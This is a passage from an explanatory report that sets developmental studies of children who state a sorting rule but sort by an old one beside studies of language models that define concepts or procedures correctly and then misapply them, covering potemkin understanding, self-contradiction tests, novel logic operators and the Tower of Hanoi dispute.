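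| Strength of the new rule | "Where do the trucks go?" | Blue truck in the shape game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No reliable answer | Wrong box |
| 0.3 | Right box | Wrong box |
| 0.7 | Right box | Right box |

The child in the middle row seems to know the rule but be unable to use it, although both responses depend on the same memory. "Where do the blue trucks go?" also requires a memory strength above 0.5, so this child gets it wrong. With these thresholds, no strength produces the opposite pattern, in which a child sorts blue trucks correctly but cannot say where trucks go.

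Morton and Munakata (2002), in *Active versus latent representations*, built the idea into a neural network, a computer model made of simple connected units. The network holds the current rule as ongoing activity (the active memory), while earlier sorting changes the strengths of its connections (the latent memory). When the active memory is weak, the network answers simple questions correctly but keeps sorting by the old rule. When it is stronger, the network switches. This shows that a system can produce the children's pattern without separate stores for knowing a rule and acting on it. It doesn't show that children's brains work this way, since a network with a different design might fit the same results.

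### Slow answers from children who perseverate

The graded account also predicts that, if support for the right box builds up faster when the rule is stronger, children who can switch should answer even the simple questions faster than children who cannot. In the invented example, suppose each child's support grows by the strength of the rule at every step, and the child points when the total reaches 2.1. A child with a strength of 0.7 takes three steps and a child with 0.3 takes seven, though both answer correctly.

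Blackwell and colleagues tested this with 42 five- and six-year-olds, using a harder game on a computer in which the children matched pictures first by shape, then by colour, then by size. Twelve of the children switched and 30 perseverated. The switchers took about 1.2 seconds on average to correctly answer simple questions about the rules, and the perseverators took about 1.7 seconds. The difference held after the researchers controlled for age and for general speed, which they measured by having the children complete drawings of boxes and lift a finger from the screen.

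The pictures on the screen varied in all three features, so the switchers might have answered faster because they were good at ignoring irrelevant features. Blackwell and colleagues therefore added a game with nothing to ignore. The screen showed only stripes and dots, and a voice asked which to tap for the stripes. The switchers were faster here too, and the speed of these answers was a better predictor of which children had switched than age or general speed.

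The researchers also checked whether the switchers were simply keener or cleverer. In a hide-and-seek game, the children had to learn which of two rocks usually hid an animal. The switchers needed 19.8 attempts on average and the perseverators 18.3, which is no real difference.

This is good evidence against the idea that perseverating children know the new rule as well as the others and only fail to hold back the old response. Accuracy alone would have hidden the difference, because the questions were so easy that both groups got them right. But the evidence is a correlation with only 12 switchers, and nobody strengthened the children's memory to see whether they would then switch. A general ability to concentrate on an instruction could also produce both the fast answers and the switching, and the rock game might miss that ability because it measures slow learning from rewards.

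### Failing to reflect on two rules together

Zelazo and his colleagues attribute the children's errors to the structure of the rules. A three-year-old can follow "trucks here, stars there" and "blue here, red there". To choose between the two pairs, the child must place them under a higher rule: if this is the shape game, use the shape pair, and if it is the colour game, use the colour pair. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules* calls this a metarule. Children must reflect on both pairs together to build one, which most start to do at around four.

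Two findings support this theory over the simple idea that young children run out of memory. Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003), in *The development of executive function in early childhood*, found that three- and four-year-olds could usually follow four rules at once as long as no two rules required different responses to the same card. *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action* (1991) tested children of about 32 months, who either answered questions about where things belonged or did a sorting task. The children did better on the questions, and helping them remember did not improve their sorting. Neither result counts against the graded account, however, because that account attributes the errors to a rule too weak to overcome its competitor, not to a forgotten rule.

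Games that have the same two levels of rules but no change of feature are a harder problem for the theory. Kirkham and colleagues describe one in which children put dogs with the dog and aeroplanes with the aeroplane, then had to do the reverse in a "silly" game. The metarule has the same form as before (if it is the silly game, swap), yet 99% of the three-year-olds managed it. Adults are also slower just after a switch on a computerised version of the card sort, although they can certainly combine the rules.

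Zelazo and colleagues revised the theory based on nine experiments of their own. They found that the old rules stay active after the switch. They also found signs that a child who sorts by colour suppresses shape to do so, and that this suppression continues after the colour game ends. The revised theory still includes reflection but adds these after-effects, which brings it much closer to its rivals.

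### Failing to shift attention

Kirkham and colleagues give a different explanation, *attentional inertia*. A child who has been treating a blue truck as a blue thing cannot easily switch to treating it as a truck. The child knows the new rule and is ready to follow it, but when a card appears that fits both games, the child's attention returns to the old feature.

They tested this by changing one detail of the game at a time. The table gives the results for three-year-olds:

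| Version | Switched |
|---|---|
| Standard | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| The child, not the experimenter, names the relevant feature of each card | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| The experimenter slips each card into an envelope before the child sorts it | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Sorted cards stay face up in the boxes | 4 of 16 (25%) |

Having the child say "truck" just before sorting helped a lot. Four-year-olds did worse when the cards were left face up, so that blue trucks lay in view under the blue star. In that version 8 of 14 switched, compared with 11 of 12 in the standard game, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The envelope made no clear difference at either age.

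These results fit both attentional inertia and the graded account. In the invented numbers above, saying "truck" might raise the strength of the shape rule from 0.3 to 0.6, and face-up cards might raise the strength of the habit from 0.5 to 0.8, enough to override the rule in a child whose rule has a strength of 0.7. Saying the feature aloud could direct attention to it, strengthen the memory of the rule, or do both. In any case, what children said affected how they sorted, which would be odd if speech and action relied on wholly separate knowledge.

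*A meta-analysis of the Dimensional Change Card Sort* (2015) pooled 69 reports covering 426 conditions and broadly confirmed that attention matters. Children switched more often when the new feature was more noticeable, and tended to do so when they named the features themselves. Separating the colour from the shape also helped, most of all when they were fully apart. Diamond, Carlson and Beck had likewise attributed the difficulty to having to think of one object first as a truck and then as a red thing. Zelazo and colleagues found no benefit from separation in their experiment, perhaps because the benefit depends on how far apart the features are.

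Attentional inertia does not easily explain the results with stripes and dots. If perseverating children have the new rule clearly in mind until a conflicting card distracts them, they should answer as fast as the other children when there is no conflict, but they were slower. Blackwell and colleagues accept that failing to suppress the old feature may play some part in perseveration. Their result is equally difficult to explain with the theory of reflection, since a question about stripes involves only one pair of rules.

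In *Stuck in the moment*, Garcia and Dick (2013) gave preschoolers the second rule again a week or a month after the first session, and 70% still sorted by the first rule, even after a month. This is hard to explain by a passing state of mind, because children don't keep attending to a truck's color for a month. Something about the first game must have lasted in long-term memory, as Morton and Munakata's latent memory would. A defender of attentional inertia could reply that seeing the cards again brings back the old way of looking at them.

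The accounts have become more similar over time. Kirkham and colleagues allow that a child may remember the rules without attending to them, which is hard to distinguish from remembering them weakly. Buss and Spencer (2014) built a model in which switching depends on attention to whole dimensions such as colour and shape, and this attention becomes more robust and precise with age. McCraw, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Field Theory of Executive Function*, followed 20 children from 30 to 54 months of age to test whether learning words for the dimensions drives the improvement, as it does in the model. The question is still open, and *Age Three*, a paper on how cognitive flexibility develops, lists six theories of the three-year-olds' error.

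None of the three main accounts needs separate knowledge for answering and for sorting. A child who cannot combine the rules, cannot look past the blueness or only weakly remembers the shape game should fail both to sort the blue truck and to answer a question about blue trucks. The matched question therefore cannot distinguish between these accounts, but it removes the reason for thinking that three-year-olds have verbal knowledge they cannot use when sorting.

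### Matching the tests

A gap between saying and doing is evidence of separate knowledge only if the two tests are matched for conflict and difficulty. The question must concern the same item as the action and offer the same tempting wrong answer. The chance of guessing right should be the same on both tests. Neither test should be so easy that nearly everyone passes, because then people with a weak grasp of the rule score the same as people with a strong one. It also helps to vary the difficulty of each test separately, as the four cases with the trucks do, to see whether the gap depends on the difficulty or the kind of response.

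By this standard, frontal patients who list "color, form and number" have passed an easy test, because the list does not commit them to a box for any particular card. Teuber's patient, who commented on each card, is a stronger case.

The decimal example at the start of this report only partly meets the standard. Claude's explanation used the same two numbers, so the tempting answer was available both times, but working through the digits one at a time may have made the comparison easier.

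## Language models that state a classification rule and label by another

In the children's game, answering the question about trucks was easier than sorting the card. Definitions may likewise be easier for language models than examples, which could help explain why models in a study by Mancoridis and colleagues defined categories correctly and then misapplied them. They call this pattern *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, the proverbial façades with nothing behind them.

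### Defining a concept and using it

The study covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, all now old, defined each concept, and the researchers accepted 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2%). The models then used the concepts in three tasks. In classification, they judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they wrote an instance that met some extra conditions. In editing, they changed or completed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

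In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers also asked it to write in this scheme, and it produced words that did not rhyme. When they asked about the result, it correctly identified the words as not rhyming.

The table shows how often each model failed after defining the concept correctly. The paper doubles only the classification rates, so that guessing gives a rate of 1.

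| Model | Classification, doubled | Classification, plain errors | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
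| All | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

### What the failure rate shows

These are high error rates for models that had just given good definitions. But since nearly all the definitions were right, counting only the cases with a right definition hardly changes the result. If the questions were spread evenly over the definitions, then

plain error rate = 0.942 × (error rate after a right definition) + 0.058 × (error rate after a wrong one)

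The first error rate is 27.5% for classification. The second could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall error rate is between 26% and 32%. For generation, the same calculation gives 38% to 43%. Measuring how often models misclassify examples, without asking for definitions, would have given almost the same numbers. The rate shows that models can define these concepts but often make mistakes when using them. It does not show that the two abilities are separate, because the same pattern would appear if using the concepts were simply a harder test than defining them.

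Mancoridis and colleagues rely on an assumption about people to draw a conclusion about understanding from the error rate. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if only a person who understands the concept can answer all of them correctly. Exams work, they argue, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every such misunderstanding. They treat asking for the definition as a keystone, so if a model gives the right definition and then misclassifies an example, it must misunderstand the concept in a way that people don't and that exams designed for people don't test for.

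The researchers did not test this assumption on people. They offer examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the rates are hard to interpret without a human baseline. It still counts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, since people would probably make fewer mistakes. The post also objects that doubling inflates the rates. That is a fair criticism of the classification rates, but the post halves the generation and editing rates as well. In game theory, each model wrote nine examples, and GPT-4o's generation rate of 0.78 is seven failures out of nine. This rate cannot have been doubled, because half of it would be three and a half failures.

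The formal definition also treats a model's grasp of a concept as a fixed function that labels every possible example right or wrong, so a single error is enough to show that the model has the wrong function. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, however, that psychologists often attribute a person's errors to limits of memory or attention rather than to a missing ability, and suggests that some errors by language models may have the same kind of explanation.

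To check whether one definition was too weak a test, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better afterwards. This is useful evidence, but the researchers credited a model with understanding only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that gets one question in twenty wrong would answer all ten correctly about 60% of the time.

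The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse, and a model can state that definition in one sentence. The generation task could ask for a table of nine outcomes with, for example, exactly four Pareto optimal, and sometimes with no repeated payoffs. The model must then compare the outcomes with one another while inventing them. Gemini and Qwen failed all nine game theory generation tasks, while Claude failed two. By the standard of the matched tests in the children's studies, defining the term and building such a table are poorly matched tasks.

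Some of the answer keys are debatable too. For the psychological biases, the researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as the correct answer, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with an outvoted psychologist. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of these posts but only 9% of the game theory examples, where the answers can be calculated. The figures include only concepts it had defined correctly, so wrong definitions are unlikely to explain the difference.

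### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have one consistent but mistaken idea of it, or several conflicting ones. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether each of its own examples was an instance. This test needs no answer key, and both tasks concern the same item.

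The models contradicted themselves on 11% of the examples overall, ranging from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 52% of the time, which is no better than chance. The paper concludes that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. That seems right for GPT-4o and Claude, but not for DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself on only 2% of its own examples while misclassifying 23.5% of other people's. It may have applied a consistent rule that differed from the required one, or written only clear-cut examples that were easy to recognise later.

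In a second automatic test, after a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. In one example, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then made up a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude answered that the two people were third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it.

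The paper counts this as a potemkin, but the answer was right. The two brothers are the great-grandfathers of the people at the reunion, so those people share the brothers' parents as great-great-grandparents, which makes them third cousins. Claude applied the rule correctly but misjudged the result, the reverse of GPT-4o's rhyming error. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate such cases and argue that they still reveal a misunderstanding, since a judge who understood the concept would have accepted the answer. However, the test doesn't show which of the two steps failed.

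The models' verdicts on these answers were wrong 31% of the time. The LessWrong post calls it puzzling that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted themselves about their own examples but got 33% and 25% of these verdicts wrong. This may be because the researchers also told the models to plant subtle errors in some answers, and counted it as a failure when the models missed those errors in grading. A model that understands the concept could still miss them by reading carelessly.

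*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the self-contradiction test to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It did not repeat the comparison of definitions with uses. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging instances they had written and 0.67 when judging non-instances. This means they contradicted themselves on about 5% of the instances and 17% of the non-instances, an average of 11%, the same as in 2025. The match may be a coincidence, since the concepts and most of the models were different, but the problem had clearly not disappeared. These models, too, are now some way behind the best.

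In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options was right, added "none of the above", and then answered the result. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Again, either step could be at fault, because the model may have left a correct option in the question.

A self-consistent model can also be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig used a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed and found that the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the errors. We would expect this if some models consistently apply a wrong rule.

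### Good rules and a poor interpreter

In all these tests, a definition counts as right if it reads well to a grader. An earlier study, *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), used a stricter standard. The researchers showed GPT-4 a few examples of inputs and outputs and asked it to propose rules that would explain them. A program, which they call a *symbolic interpreter*, then applied each rule to the examples to check whether it gave the right outputs. GPT-4 received a list of the examples that the best rule got wrong and could revise the rule. If "select the smallest item" fits the first two examples but not the third, the feedback might lead GPT-4 to propose "select the first item" instead.

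There are four kinds of task. In the one closest to classification, some objects set off a machine and others do not, and the model has to work out which ones do. The other three involve translating commands in a small made-up language, changing lists of numbers, and changing small coloured grids. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which every new example came out right.

| Task | Program applies GPT-4's rule | GPT-4 replaces the program | GPT-4 answers without stating a rule |
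|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and machine | 59 | 32 | 28 |
| Made-up language | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Number lists | 61 | 52 | 40 |
| Small grids | 15 | 9 | 14 |

The first two columns differ in more than how the rule was applied. When GPT-4 took the program's place, it also had to check its own proposals, so it may have ended up with worse rules. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a second test that kept the rules from the first column and had GPT-4 apply them to new examples. Accuracy fell on all four kinds of task, and on the made-up language it fell from over 80% to almost zero.

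This is better evidence of a mismatch than a good definition followed by a wrong label. The program got the right answers from the same rules, so the rules contained everything needed. The drop is so large partly because the scoring gives no credit for a task unless every example is right. A model that gets each example right 80% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 11% of the time. The made-up language also requires a model to apply rules within rules, so an early mistake makes the later steps wrong, as in the multi-step procedures of the next section. Qiu and colleagues find gaps this large puzzling, though they do not claim that a language model should match a symbolic interpreter.

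For the lists and grids, the interpreter was partly a language model, which translated each rule from English into Python code that the computer then ran. Models could usually express the rule accurately as a program, so the difficulty for GPT-4 on those tasks was carrying it out step by step in text.

The last column shows that when GPT-4 translated commands in the made-up language without stating any rule, it got 62% of the individual examples right but never completed a whole task. Many of its right answers must therefore have come from something other than consistent use of the required rule.

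### Right rules and right grids

Qiu's study tests whether a rule works. Beger and colleagues also checked whether it was the rule the puzzle's designers intended. One team member compared each model's stated rule with the designers' rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the team discussed any disagreements. They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted all the demonstrations in some other way, and those that did not fit. As a check, four raters independently classified 192 rules, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

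In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. When the colours were written as numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels, but this rule happened to work for every demonstration. It failed on the test grid, and only an item like that, where the two rules give different answers, could show that the proposed rule was wrong.

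The table adds the other two models to the earlier results for o3. Each row covers 480 puzzles, and the counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model and format | Right grids | Intended rule but wrong grid | Right grid but some other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 363 | 11 of 275 (4%) | 99 of 363 (27%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 264 | 64 of 276 (23%) | 49 of 264 (19%) |
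| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 290 | 11 of 221 (5%) | 80 of 290 (28%) |
| o3, images | 140 | 94 of 192 (49%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 33 | 50 of 69 (72%) | 13 of 33 (39%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 28 | 91 of 113 (81%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |

With numbers, only Claude often stated the intended rule and then produced the wrong grid. Some of those grids were marked wrong because of formatting, such as commas between the rows. When the team accepted other formats, about 20 more of Claude's grids counted as correct. If all of these came with the intended rule, Claude's rate of stating that rule but producing a wrong grid would fall from 23% to 16%.

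When the puzzles were given as numbers, models more often made the opposite mismatch, producing the right grid but stating a rule that missed the intended idea or did not even fit the demonstrations. People did this too, but less often, in about 9% of the right grids whose rules the team could classify. People saw the puzzles as images, however, and numbers may allow shortcuts that images do not. The team had no human rules for wrong grids, so the study can't show how often people state the intended rule and then draw the wrong grid.

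The models did much worse with images. Without the ability to run code, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles given as numbers and only 6% of those given as images. With code, it solved 29% of the image puzzles, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grid. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The gap was widest for Gemini, which stated the rule 23.5% of the time and produced the right grid 5.8% of the time. Most of Gemini's failures, like o3's, probably came from misreading the picture. The team found visual errors in 77% of Gemini's image answers, and 94% of its grids matched the rule it stated.

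Producing the grid is also hard in itself. In one group of puzzles, the solver has to remove stray marks and copy everything else exactly, so a model can correctly identify what to remove and still make a mistake in copying the rest. People got 89% of these puzzles right, while o3 got 47% even with numbers. On counting puzzles, where the output is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% and people 61%.

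### Supplying the rule or the observation

To separate misreading an input from misapplying a rule, researchers can give the model whatever it might be missing. Wei, Ma and Chen (2026), in *AuDiR*, did this with 201 multiple-choice questions about sounds, which they put to Google's Gemini-3.8-flash. One set of questions asks how fast a car was going as it passed a microphone. The engine sounds higher as the car approaches and lower as it moves away, and the speed follows from the two frequencies:

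speed = speed of sound × (higher − lower) ÷ (higher + lower)

If the engine tone drops from 210 to 190 hertz, the speed is 343 × 20 ÷ 400, or about 17 metres per second (62 km/h). To answer from the recording, a model has to identify the two tones, use the right formula and do the arithmetic.

The model answered three versions of each question. The first gave it only the recording and the question, the second added the rule in words, and the third added a sentence stating what the recording contained, such as the two frequencies. Wei and colleagues labelled each question by the first version that the model answered correctly.

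| First right answer | Label | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| With no help | Capable | 59 |
| With the rule | Missing knowledge | 20 |
| With the rule and the observation | Failed perception | 122 |
| Never | Failed application | 0 |

Accuracy was 29.3% when the model was given neither the rule nor the observation, 31.3% when it was given the rule, and 98.5% when it was also given the observation in writing. The model could almost always apply a written rule to written observations, so a general inability to apply rules can't explain its errors on the recordings.

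Wei and colleagues also asked the model to state the rule for each of the 18 kinds of question. In a separate call, the same model judged ten of its rules to be equivalent to the correct ones. The published percentages imply that, without help, it correctly answered 27 of the 107 questions of those ten kinds, or 25%, the rate expected from guessing. By the formula for the knowing-doing gap, it stated the right rule but gave the wrong answer 75% of the time. When given the observation in writing, it answered 104 of the 107 correctly. As with the image puzzles, most of the gap came from failing to extract the right information from the input.

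The labels are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Each question has four options, so guessing would put about 50 of the 201 questions in the "capable" group, which had 59. If the model guessed again on the other 142, it would get about 35 right, and all of them would count as "missing knowledge". That group had 20 questions, so the model may have lacked the rule for few of them. Adding the rule also turned 16 right answers into wrong ones.

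The model may sometimes have failed to apply the rule, even though the count for failed application is zero. It got three questions wrong with everything supplied, but it had answered each of them correctly at an earlier stage, perhaps by luck. If it couldn't apply the rule to a question and guessed each time, it would guess wrong all three times only 42% of the time.

The model never received the observation without the rule, so some of the 122 questions labelled as perception failures may also have involved missing knowledge. Besides making up for poor hearing, a sentence that states two frequencies picks out the relevant features of the sound and puts them in a form that suits the formula. The model might have registered both tones but failed to connect them with the rule, and the sentence would have fixed that too. The checks on these sentences are also incomplete. When Wei and colleagues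 measured the sounds again by another method, the results disagreed with the sentence for 18 of the 97 questions they could compare.

The same method could help explain some of the potemkin results. Language models receive text as tokens, which do not directly show how words sound, so a model might know what a slant rhyme or a haiku is and still misjudge an example because it gets the sounds or syllables wrong. Supplying pronunciations or syllable counts would test this. It would probably help less with game theory, where the payoffs are already in the text.

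## Language models that state a procedure and carry out another

Once Google's Gemini had both the rule and the observation in writing, it correctly answered almost every question about sounds. Those rules took only a step or two to apply. When a procedure takes many steps, a model can have the whole procedure in its prompt and still answer as if following a different one.

### Working through an unfamiliar operator

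Rao and colleagues built their logic problems, the Novel Operator Test, to separate an operator's name from what it does. Each problem prints the operator's table, gives the values of the inputs and asks for the result of a chain. This is the table for DREM:

| First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | False |
| False | False | True |

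Suppose A is True, B and C are False, and the question asks for (A DREM B) DREM C. The second row gives False for A DREM B. The second step combines that False with C, which is also False, so the last row gives the answer, True. Using AND instead would give False at both steps. AND accounts for all 14 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors on two-step DREM problems.

Rao and colleagues also report that in chains of three to five steps the errors match XOR, which is True when its inputs differ. XOR is the opposite of DREM, so a chain of XOR and a chain of DREM always give opposite answers over an odd number of steps. With only two possible answers, every DREM error at three or five steps matches XOR, whatever caused it, so the match is not evidence of a second wrong rule. At four steps the two chains always agree, so no error can match XOR.

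The test has nine operators: four familiar ones, four with made-up names, and ZENT, which has the same table as XOR under a made-up name. At five steps, no model did clearly worse on ZENT than on XOR, so the unfamiliar name was not the difficulty. At two steps, GPT-4o did better on ZENT (82%) than on XOR (62%). It answered every XOR problem in a single token but wrote an average of 52 tokens per ZENT problem. The familiar name seems to have led it to answer immediately, without using the table.

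GPT-4o also did better on some longer problems than on shorter ones. TARN is True only when both inputs are False. On two-step TARN problems, GPT-4o wrote about five tokens each and got 36% right, about what it would have scored by always answering True. On three-step TARN problems, it wrote about 321 tokens each and got 98% right. The standard prompt asked for only True or False, which helps explain the short answers. When Rao and colleagues asked for step-by-step working, accuracy on a smaller set of two-step TARN problems rose from 33% to 100%.

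Llama 3.1 70B shows the same pattern on nine-step problems with an operator called QUEX. It scored 40%, and its wrong answers averaged two tokens, compared with 340 for its right ones. The model could carry out the procedure but often didn't start it.

### Right steps followed by a wrong answer

Claude's errors on seven-step problems were different because it had written out its working. It made 31 errors in 450 problems. Each time, every written step was correct and the last one gave True, but Claude then answered False. When Rao and colleagues presented the working in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced, Claude answered correctly all 31 times and GPT-4o 30 times. In chains that mixed several operators, 17 of Claude's 19 errors had the same form.

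The researchers then tried forced lookup, a prompt that makes the model use the table. For each step, the prompt names the innermost expression and tells the model to find the matching row and write down the result. In a separate run of 300 seven-step problems, Claude made 34 errors with the ordinary prompt and none with forced lookup. On two-step problems, forced lookup raised GPT-4o's accuracy on TARN by 62 percentage points and Claude's on DREM by 30.

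The seven-step errors are among the clearest mismatches in this literature, since the correct result and the wrong answer appear in the same response. They are also odd, because Claude got every eight-step problem with a made-up operator name right. Rao and colleagues suggest that seven steps is just too long for Claude to summarise reliably and that it becomes more careful at eight, but they did not test this.

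They also call the failure structural rather than random, because the error rate stayed at about 6% when they varied the randomness in Claude's choice of tokens. But when they reran the 31 original problems with no added randomness, fewer than half went wrong in the same way. A stable error rate with changing failures looks more like occasional slips than a fixed wrong rule.

Forced lookup also combines two changes, because it makes the model write each step in a set form and end with a labelled line for the final answer. Claude's seven-step working was already correct, so the labelled line alone might have fixed these errors. It might also have prevented a scoring program from picking the wrong word out of a long response. The check in new conversations would not catch such a scoring mistake, because it tested only the last step. Adding only the labelled line to the ordinary prompt would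 show which change mattered.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a *reasoning model*, which writes out its working at length before it answers, made only two errors in 4,500 problems of one to ten steps. The other models' failures were therefore not caused by a general inability of language models to follow a printed table.

A gap like this can easily arise by accident. In an earlier version of the experiment, which limited responses to 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on five-step XOR problems and 44% on ZENT, because the limit cut off its longer working on ZENT. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100%.

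### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, researchers argued over whether output limits could also explain a much more publicised failure. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard algorithm refers to itself:

1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg.
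2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks on top of it.

The first and third steps use the same algorithm on a smaller stack. With three disks, the moves are small to right, medium to middle, small to middle, large to right, small to left, medium to right and small to right. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

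Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to several reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at about eight, which takes 255. The researchers then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble following the steps of a solution as well as finding one.

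The models probably knew the algorithm already. In one published example, Claude wrote it out unprompted while solving a puzzle with two disks. If the models did know it, adding it to the prompt gave them no new information, and the result supports the view that they had difficulty carrying it out.

The result is less informative for Checker Jumping, the other puzzle on which Shojaee and colleagues tried this. The player swaps two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping them. The supplied algorithm is a search that tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it faithfully would have to write out all the dead ends too.

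The scoring makes the breakdown look sharper than it may be, because one illegal move anywhere fails the whole solution. Suppose a model follows the right algorithm but slips on one move in every hundred, at random:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This imaginary model would seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle somewhere between five and ten disks, though it follows the same rule throughout. The real models made their first mistake around move 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten, so slip rates of one or two per hundred moves are about right.

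But a constant slip rate does not fully explain the failures. With twelve disks, models sometimes went wrong before move 50, although they had made over 100 correct moves with ten. They also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles got too hard for them. Both findings suggest they worked less carefully on the largest puzzles. Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't seem to cause the slips, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without it.

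### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) describes the main reply, which it associates with Lawsen. According to this reply, a full solution to a large puzzle is nearly as long as the longest response a model can give, so a model might be able to solve the puzzle but cut its answer short.

That could be true of the largest puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens, thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. But eight disks need only about 2,600, which leaves most of the budget for reasoning. When *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens, none of the responses ran out of tokens.

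Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested more directly whether output length explained the failures. They kept each response short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so output length is an unlikely explanation for failures at that size. However, a mistake in any batch ended the attempt, so the chance of failure could still grow with the number of moves.

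When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and struggled with as few as four disks. In most attempts they made no illegal moves, but they didn't follow the algorithm that solves the puzzle and went back and forth without finishing.

A model can also lose track of the position. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then put the fifth disk on a peg that already held a smaller one. It continued with illegal moves and announced that it had finished at move 63, which is the number of moves for six disks. A seven-disk puzzle takes 127.

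The critics had a stronger case about another of the puzzles, River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs made up of an actor and their agent have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures.

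On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but the crossings can repeat one simple pattern: two pairs cross and one comes back. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Evidently, a long answer is not hard in itself if the model can repeat the same few moves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings, so the unsolvable puzzles don't explain all the failures.

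All these results come from 2025 models, so the breaking point at about eight disks may not apply to current ones. The models also had to write out every move. A model that can run code could instead turn the algorithm into a program that produces the moves, much as a program applied GPT-4's rules in the study by Qiu and colleagues.

### A rule for choosing between options

In the Tower of Hanoi, a model has to carry out hundreds of steps. In the bandit problem that Schmied and colleagues gave to Gemma2 27B, it only has to calculate a score for each option and take the highest. The algorithm, known as the *upper confidence bound* rule, uses this score:

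score = average payoff so far + √(2 × ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the player has tried the option, *t* is the number of the current turn, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about an option. Suppose a player has pressed three buttons ten times in all and is about to take turn 11:

| Button | Times pressed | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
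|---|---|---|---|---|
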